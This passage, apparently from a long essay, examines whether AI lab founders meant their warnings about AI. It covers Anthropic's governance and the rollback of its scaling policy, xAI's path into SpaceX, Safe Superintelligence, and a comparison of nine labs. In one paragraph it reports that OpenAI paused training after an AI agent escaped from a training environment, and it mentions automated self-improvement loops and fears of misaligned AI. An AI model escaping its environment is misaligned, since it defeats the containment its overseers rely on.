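|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |
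| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 9% of the company. Their single Class F share gives them control of the general vote, and so of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If most of them can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not in the group. The company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

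Anthropic justified giving the founders these votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Requiring a majority of seven people is a better safeguard than relying on one, and the trust still has more board seats than the founders, so they have much less control than Musk asked for at OpenAI in 2017. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust offers the least protection against the insiders who run the company and the most against outside investors, who now have little power anyway, and it would matter most after the founders have gone.

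The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Inquisitr valued at $112 billion at the offering price, but they have not yet given away most of what they pledged. They could do so without losing control because the Class F share does not depend on how much stock they own. Anthropic has also already put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

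Anthropic's most specific early promise was about when it would pause training more powerful models. It made this promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft.

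Anthropic promised to test its models as they grew. If one was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. The only stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before invoking this exception. This promise was stronger than anything in OpenAI's Charter because, outside that exception, it did not depend on what a competitor was doing, and because tests could show when it applied. However, Anthropic wrote and ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

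In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to apply the level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a weapon. But Anthropic met the level 3 security standard partly by narrowing it shortly beforehand, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version of the policy requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a roadmap of planned safety work. Anthropic still says it would delay development, but only if it thinks both that it is leading the race and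 that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Kaplan's reason is serious. If the most careful lab stops and the others continue, people who take fewer precautions will lead AI development. But the founders, who had already left one AI lab to start a competitor, knew this when they made the promise in 2023. Since then, the speed of AI progress had changed, and so had Anthropic, which was by then worth $380 billion. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, whose appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February, and the trust did not prevent this change.

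Anthropic wrote in *Core Views* that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing suggests that its reasoning has since changed considerably. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any slowdown in frontier development to apply to the whole industry. He also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, and reported its claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

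Anthropic's current promise is to slow down if it judges that it is ahead. This is close to the reverse of OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing if it judged that a careful rival was ahead.

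## Did later labs also start from a fear of AI?

Of nine labs founded since 2022, only two started from a declared fear of AI. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 while warning that AI could destroy civilisation, and in 2024 Ilya Sutskever named his new lab Safe Superintelligence. The founders of the other seven either said little about catastrophe when they launched or thought the idea absurd. Three of those seven labs still raised at least as much in their first funding round as Safe Superintelligence did.

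### xAI and the pause letter

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model five days later. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, whose first research grants Musk had paid for, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose the pause if the labs would not agree. Musk signed it, as did Jaan Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The press did not report Musk's new company until April.

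The pause would hardly have held Musk back. xAI had no model yet, and a six-month pause would have ended in September. xAI began rolling out its chatbot, Grok, in November, and the first version was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own tests, so the pause would not have applied to it anyway. OpenAI, which Musk had left in 2018 after losing a fight for control, had the most to lose.

Musk may still have signed sincerely. He had been giving the same warning since 2014, and in April 2016 he told Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI wanted to build safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions", according to an email that Field describes. Russell and Bengio, academics with no rival lab to protect, signed the same text. But a founder's warning is better evidence of fear when acting on it would hurt him, and acting on this one would have given xAI time to catch up.

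When Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would try to build it well. Altman had made the same argument eight years earlier in his first email to Musk about OpenAI.

### Safety through curiosity

Musk's theory is that an AI will be safe if its main goal is to find the truth. In 2023 he argued that training an AI to give politically acceptable answers teaches it to lie, which makes it dangerous. He also argued that an AI curious about the universe would keep people alive, because humanity makes the universe more interesting.

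Musk's point about lying has some force, because people can correct a machine more easily if it tells them honestly what it is doing and why. His point about curiosity is much weaker, because finding something interesting is not the same as wishing it well. Biologists find mice interesting but still kill them in experiments. Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator is also a truth-seeking machine, since its only goal is to find the correct answer to a mathematical problem. More accurate beliefs would only make it better at pursuing that goal. Musk also did not explain how to train a machine to be curious in the right way.

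The theory has since lost most of its connection to safety. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed after the company bought xAI, defines truth-seeking in terms of accuracy, as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. In the filing's summary, SpaceX presents living on a single planet as the main threat to human survival, and AI mostly as a reason to build more rockets and solar-powered data centres in orbit.

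### From benefit corporation to SpaceX

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* adds that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company against this purpose every year, and required xAI to publish a report.

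Musk ended xAI's status as a public benefit corporation after about fourteen months. Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* dates the change to no later than 9 May 2024. Musk did not announce it, and at the time he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation a year later. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits CNBC with the discovery and notes that xAI no longer had the same social and environmental obligations.

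Nothing suggests that Musk had become less afraid of AI. In March 2024, two months before the change, he said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Money is a more likely reason. On 26 May, less than three weeks after the status ended, xAI announced a $6 billion round from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, two of the largest venture capital firms. But there is no evidence that these investors asked for the change, and many investors have bought shares in Anthropic, which is still a PBC.

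At the end of 2023, xAI had raised about $135 million of the $1 billion it was seeking. It bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and by January 2026 it had announced funding rounds worth roughly $42 billion, including some debt.

SpaceX then bought xAI in a share exchange on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had tested that price. A day later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as billions of dollars in debt, with little revenue from outside Musk's other businesses, and facing regulators after Grok had spread sexualised images.

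The accounts in SpaceX's filing show why xAI needed a parent company. In 2025 the AI business, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, and it spent another $12.7 billion on data centres and equipment. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion that year. Andrej Karpathy had suggested in 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as a "cash cow". Musk eventually did this with xAI and SpaceX, but Starlink's profit could not cover the AI business's costs, so SpaceX turned to the stock market. It raised $75 billion when it listed on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). Its AI revenue in the second quarter was $2.56 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier (Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026)).

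xAI no longer exists as a separate company. it-daily's *Following the merger* reports that its products now carry the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to elect the whole board. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Sutskever had refused to build a company in which Musk could gain absolute control of AGI. He now has something close to that control over the lab he founded six years later.

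### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said the lab's only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would release nothing else first. Sutskever said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, rather than as in keeping a chatbot polite.

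The founders presented this as a way to escape commercial pressure. Without products, they said, SSI would have no customers to satisfy or release dates to meet, and could "scale in peace". This addressed a real problem at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where researchers had to serve a business that shipped new models every few months. But the founders also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not say how outsiders could tell whether safety was ahead, and a lab that publishes nothing is hard to check. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese report on the lab by 机器之心, found that SSI had released no research in its first two years.

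SSI raised $1 billion on this promise in September 2024, at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, with Alphabet and Nvidia among the investors, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Meta tried to buy the company that spring. Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross instead, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

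In July 2026 Nvidia made a much larger investment, after seeing some of SSI's secret research. The companies did not publish the terms. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, although it still had no product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. The three reported investments add up to $8 billion, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Globes also expected SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips.

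SSI's founders had said they would skip intermediate products, but by then that promise was in doubt. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said the lab planned to release its first model that month. Globes cited estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI, which had more than 50 employees by that point, does not seem to have released a model by early December. Any model short of superintelligence would be an intermediate product. There may be good safety reasons to release one, since ordinary use exposes faults that a lab's own tests miss, but commercial pressure would lead to the same decision.

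SSI also has no known legal protection for its mission. It appears from the public record to be an ordinary for-profit company, with no trust, controlling charity or profit cap. Its independence depends on Sutskever and on the patience of its investors.

### Seven other labs

The table compares both labs with seven others. Discovery Loop and Yann LeCun's company have not yet trained a frontier model, and Meta's unit belongs to an existing firm, so these three are looser comparisons.

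| Lab | Founders | Date | First money | Legal form at the start | Stated risk view at launch | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman, Karén Simonyan | March 2022 | $225 million | PBC | Little; the launch was about talking to computers in plain language | Most staff moved to Microsoft in 2024 |
| xAI | Elon Musk and 11 others | March 2023 | About $135 million by December 2023 | Nevada benefit corporation | AI could end humanity; a truth-seeking AI would be safer | Dropped benefit status in 2024; now part of SpaceX |
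| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | April 2023 | €105 million | Ordinary company | Worry about dependence on American labs, not about extinction | Kept some of its best models closed from 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | July 2023 | Undisclosed, from his hedge fund | Ordinary company | None | Became famous with its R1 model in January 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | June 2024 | $1 billion | Ordinary company, as far as is known | Safety is the central technical problem | Gross left; first model expected |
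| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph and others | February 2025 | $2 billion | PBC | Misuse of its models | Several founders left; first model in July 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, with Alexandr Wang in charge | June 2025 | Meta's own | Unit of a listed company | "Novel safety concerns", not spelled out | Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 |
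| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | Ordinary company | LeCun rejects fears of extinction | Too new to tell |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | PBC | None | Too new to tell |

Inflection is the hardest of these to classify. Suleyman had helped negotiate DeepMind's ethics board, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but he launched Inflection as a maker of friendly personal assistants. In March 2024 he, Simonyan and most of their roughly 70 colleagues joined Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff four months earlier. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation throughout, but its legal purpose bound only its directors and did not oblige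 the researchers to stay.

Mistral's founders, who came from DeepMind and Meta, were worried about a different danger. In the memo they used to raise their first round, they described Europe's dependence on a few closed American models as a serious political problem and proposed open models as the remedy. Mensch, one of the founders, later compared talk of AGI to talk of creating God, and said that he was an atheist. Lightspeed, the venture firm that led Mistral's first round, also led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic less than two years later, so it evidently did not require the founders it backed to agree about extinction risk.

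DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, voiced no fear of AI. In a 2023 interview, he said he was pursuing AGI mainly out of curiosity about the nature of intelligence. He also doubted that venture capitalists would fund pure research, because they want to sell their shares within a few years. He funded DeepSeek from High-Flyer, his hedge fund in Hangzhou, so he had no outside investors to persuade. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. DeepSeek then published its models and many of its methods, which brought it closer than OpenAI to the openness that OpenAI promised in 2015.

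Thinking Machines most resembles SSI, because a senior OpenAI figure started each within months of leaving. Murati spoke of preventing misuse and sharing safety research with outsiders, but she did not build the company's identity around the risk of catastrophe. In July 2025, before releasing any product, she raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. The amount raised was twice that of SSI's first round, and the valuation was more than twice as high. Nvidia invested in both labs.

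Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs after Meta's models fell behind. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put its chief executive, Wang, in charge of the new unit. Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence. This was much the same idea as Altman's 2015 plan to use general AI for "individual empowerment", but Zuckerberg presented it mainly as the most appealing future rather than, as Altman had, the safest.

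LeCun ran Meta's AI research for a decade and has called the fear that AI will take over the world preposterously ridiculous. He thinks language models are a dead end, and he left to build systems that learn how the physical world works. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in its first round in March 2026. Sutskever, who disagrees with LeCun about whether AI might kill everyone, raised almost the same sum in his first round. Like LeCun, he thinks the industry needs new ideas, and he tells investors that simply enlarging today's models will not be enough.

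Discovery Loop differs most from the labs that started from a fear of AI. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company wants people to benefit sooner from scientific and technical progress, and did not mention catastrophe or safety. He also mentioned more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure. The classic argument for existential risk starts from machines that improve machines, but Dean presents them as welcome progress. The 200 or so individual investors include Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and LeCun.

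### Does fear predict an unusual legal form?

The table gives only weak evidence that worried founders were more likely to set up benefit corporations. Musk and Sutskever clearly belong among the worried founders, and Suleyman probably does. Two of their three labs began as benefit corporations, compared with two of the other six. If someone picked three of the nine labs at random, at least two would be benefit corporations about 40% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. After Musk dropped xAI's benefit corporation status, the proportion was one in three in both groups.

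Nine labs are too few to settle the question, and reclassifying a single founder changes the answer. Some legal scholars count Murati among OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers. If she is counted among the worried founders, three of that group's four labs began as benefit corporations, compared with one of the other five. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

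Whether a lab became a public benefit corporation (PBC) correlates more closely with its nationality than with its founders' fear of AI. Five of the nine labs were new American companies, and all of those except Safe Superintelligence became PBCs. Of the other four, Mistral and AMI Labs are in Paris, DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, and Meta's unit has no legal form of its own. By 2025 the PBC seems to have become the normal choice for ambitious American AI start-ups, whatever their founders thought about extinction.

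Choosing to be a PBC also carries little legal risk. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that no court has held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars cannot find any case brought to enforce one. The form mostly gives directors permission to put other things before profit. Axios reported that Dean told The New York Times that, outside Google, his team might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest. A PBC is useful to a founder who wants that freedom, but it does little to restrain one who changes his mind, as Musk showed in 2024.

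A stricter test is whether anyone without a financial stake can overrule the owners. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust can, at least in theory. None of the nine later labs is known to have set up a similar body, including those whose founders feared AI most. Several instead concentrated power in one person. Musk holds 82.4% of SpaceX's votes, Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's, and Murati's vote reportedly outweighs those of the rest of her board.

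Sutskever had a particular reason to avoid independent directors. In November 2023 he sat on OpenAI's board with three of them, and staff forced the board to back down within days by threatening to leave. A founder could reasonably conclude that it is safer to control the lab himself. But founder control protects the public only if the founder's judgement stays sound, and Sutskever argued against relying on one person's judgement in his 2017 email to Musk.

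### Could founders raise as much without the warnings?

At least after 2022, labs could raise large first rounds without starting from a fear of AI. The size of these rounds tracked their date much more closely than the founders' fears. Inflection, xAI and Mistral, all founded in 2022 or 2023, each started with between about $110 million and $225 million. The later labs SSI, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop each started with between $1 billion and $2 billion. In both groups, a lab whose launch had little to do with catastrophe raised the most.

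The founding dates therefore confound any comparison between labs started before and after ChatGPT. Investors who had watched it gain 100 million users in about two months were willing to fund almost any team with a strong record. Dean could raise $1.2 billion in 2026 without mentioning danger, but we can't infer from that whether Dario Amodei could have raised $124 million in 2021 the same way.

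The closest comparison from before ChatGPT is between Inflection and Anthropic. By the spring of 2022, Inflection had raised $225 million in early funding and Anthropic $704 million. Roughly $500 million of Anthropic's total came from Sam Bankman-Fried, and without it Anthropic would have raised around $204 million, slightly less than Inflection. A single pair of labs is very thin evidence, but it suggests that concern about AI attracted one unusually large backer rather than leading investors in general to pay more.

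The investors' behaviour is probably better evidence. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". His firm later invested in SSI, whose founder takes that possibility very seriously, as well as in xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines. Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI in 2019 and helped lead Discovery Loop's round in 2026. These firms seem to have invested because of the founders' technical records. Every lab in the table that sold shares had at least one founder who had done well-known work at Google, DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI.

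Dean also attracted recruits without warning about AI's dangers. He received thousands of applications within a day of launching and had a team of 43 by December. Talk of danger may still have helped some labs hire, because some researchers will only work where they think people take the danger seriously. The table does not show how many such researchers there are. It also leaves out founders who tried to start a frontier lab but could not raise the money, so it cannot show whether founders who ignored the danger failed more or less often than others.

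## Did founders mean their warnings, and what did the warnings bring them?

On the whole, the founders who warned about AI probably meant it. Altman, Musk and Legg all gave warnings before they had a lab to promote, and OpenAI's founders also discussed the danger in private emails. But they knew that a reputation for caring about safety helped them hire. The warnings seem to have brought the early labs some recruits and a few large donors. There is much less evidence that they won over ordinary investors or led to laws that suit the labs. By 2026 the warnings may have been hurting the labs' standing with the public.

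### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the founders believed what they said. If so, we would expect them to have said similar things in private and to have sometimes accepted a loss for safety.

Founders may also have used the warnings to attract researchers who wanted to work on something important, worried donors looking for somebody to trust, and journalists who wanted a story. A founder with this motive would warn the audiences he needed and change his message when he needed a different audience.

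Or the warnings may have been a way to influence the law. If AI might kill everyone, a government could decide that only a few licensed companies should build it. A big lab that wanted this would support strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

One founder could have all three motives. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous has good reason to hire people who agree and to ask for laws regulating it, and both might also help his company. A believer and a cynic might give the same public warning, so private remarks and expensive decisions are better evidence of what a founder believes.

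### The moral high ground

On 31 January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that he would publicly distance himself from OpenAI unless they fixed its problems. Greg Brockman replied that evening with a long plan. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice and "be perceived as" a place that provided a public good to researchers.

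Brockman's reason for more safety work was that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," although this sounds like a publicity plan. He wanted real work on controlling AI instead of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions, and he said OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He seems to have seen no conflict between doing the work and getting credit for it.

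The email is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because Brockman was writing to the lab's biggest donor, who cared about this subject and was threatening to leave. He also wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. So he thought the danger was serious but also held the convenient belief that his own lab would soon deal with most of it.

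Better evidence comes from a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected to Musk's terms. They blamed themselves for ignoring the question of who would control AGI, and compared this to AI experts dismissing safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They had little to gain by telling Musk this.

The emails also show that the moral high ground helped OpenAI recruit. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI lost candidates "pretty much only" over pay. However, the founders had left extinction out of their launch announcement. They offered recruits a lab that would share AI with everyone, and we can't tell how many joined because they feared a catastrophe.

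Investors seem to have responded to the prospect of AGI rather than to warnings about it. In the same 2018 email, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He did not say that fear had persuaded any of them.

### What founders gave up

OpenAI's first researchers accepted less than Google or Facebook would have paid them. Altman went further and took no shares. In October 2022 he texted Musk that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had, and reminded Musk that he had turned down an offer of shares himself. But in 2017 Altman had been in line for shares in the for-profit company that the founders discussed.

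Altman's refusal to take shares suggests that he did not run OpenAI mainly to get rich from it, though he was already wealthy. It is weaker evidence that he feared AI, because someone who mainly wanted influence might have made the same choice. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only directors without a stake could vote when the mission and investors' interests conflicted, so he kept his vote in those cases by taking no shares.

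Delays are a more direct test of whether founders meant their warnings. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI. Altman and Brockman said it came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the pause followed a security failure, so OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop.

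Anthropic's latest delay is somewhat better evidence that its founders meant their warnings. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said the company would start the main training of its next model in January instead of November, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Losing six weeks matters when rivals release models every few months. But Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the announcement could not affect the price at which the company sold them.

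Labs do not deserve credit for every delay. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). All four once banned military uses of their models and have since sought defence work. If founders believed their warnings, that belief was not enough to make them keep these promises when rivals carried on.

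A common objection is that anyone who really believed the warnings would quit. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop them from living normally. He said they might be "dead or enslaved", or suffer from the collateral damage. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) asked why people who believe this are not "ripping the wires out of the walls".

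Christiano could answer that if he resigned, OpenAI would continue without him and the Foundation would lose a worried director. This is the founders' old argument that somebody will build AGI anyway. The reply is reasonable, but it makes belief very hard to test, because a director could use it to excuse almost anything short of resigning. A better test would be whether worried directors vote to stop something when it matters.

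### How Altman's language changed

Altman's warnings have varied more than those of most founders. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He told a conference the same year that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. People often share only the first half. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* interprets the full remark as acknowledging a tension rather than making a forecast. Critics like the remark, probably because Altman predicted both catastrophe and business success.

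In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of other researchers and executives also signed. The statement contained no probability or specific proposal, so people who disagreed about the size of the danger and the remedy could all sign it. A lab's chief executive risked little by signing. But the risk of extinction became harder to dismiss as a fringe concern once the people building the technology had signed the statement.

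Altman's other warnings that year were often about competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he told ABC News that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology, and that others would not "put some of the safety limits that we put on it". This may well have been true, but it also promoted OpenAI.

By 2025 Altman sounded much more cheerful. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up his 2025 essay on a "gentle singularity" as claiming that AI was "all upside". But in July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next", and compared AI researchers to the Manhattan Project scientists who looked at their creation and asked, "what have we done?" *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the interview.

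A criminal complaint alleges that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote that day that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that the public had begun to believe them.

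His own rhetoric escalated again that autumn. On 14 September he said the world must avoid both losing control of AI and letting it give one person, company or country enormous power, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which labs could raise as safety methods improved. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

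The two dangers Altman describes in 2026 are the same two that worried him in 2015, when he wrote publicly about a machine that nobody controls and privately about Google building advanced AI first. He talked about them less in 2025, when OpenAI was changing its structure to attract capital. If he had used fear mainly to raise money, he should have talked about them more that year. He may have thought that investors preferred good news, or he may have been less worried. In 2026, OpenAI's own models gave him new reasons to worry, but Congress was also starting to consider serious AI laws, so his motives are still hard to separate.

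### Is doom a sales pitch?

Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio made a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The argument has some force, because an executive who says his software frightens him is still claiming that it is exceptionally powerful, but he sounds more honest than if he boasted about it. He also presents himself as the person who can be trusted with it.

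The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a criticism that does not depend on anybody lying. In their book *The AI Con*, quoted in Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, they call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both assume that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Bender and Hanna think there is little or no evidence for the doomers' scenarios. Bender and colleagues accept that many of the warnings are sincere, describing a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They also recommend *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, which compares the labs to empires that justify what they take by appealing to a higher mission.

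The most direct reply comes from Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he pointed out that experts with no ties to the labs worry just as much. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also noted that the labs' leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies.

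His second point is right about Altman, Musk and Legg but only partly right about Amodei, who was unpersuaded in 2011 and gave his best-known warnings after founding Anthropic. The survey is good evidence that people can hold these fears without a financial motive, but it does not show why any particular executive talks about them or whether doing so helps sales.

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, apparently thought fear was a poor sales pitch. In an April 2026 memo to staff, quoted by Platformer, she wrote that Anthropic's story relied on fear, restriction, and the belief that only a few elites should control AI. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called her description of Anthropic a caricature.

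According to Platformer, Anthropic was then reporting annualized revenue of $30 billion, while OpenAI had last reported $25 billion. Dresser said Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by about $8 billion, which would put OpenAI slightly ahead. Either way, Anthropic's warnings had not driven its customers away. But businesses probably bought Claude because it was good at their work, and Mistral and DeepSeek found users without such warnings.

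### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told Wired that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us", as the magazine's headline put it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial, arguing that a big enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

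Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in a consistent New York Times style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter.

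If the distraction claim were right, people who had just read about extinction would have cared less about present harms. The table shows how their ratings of present harms differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|
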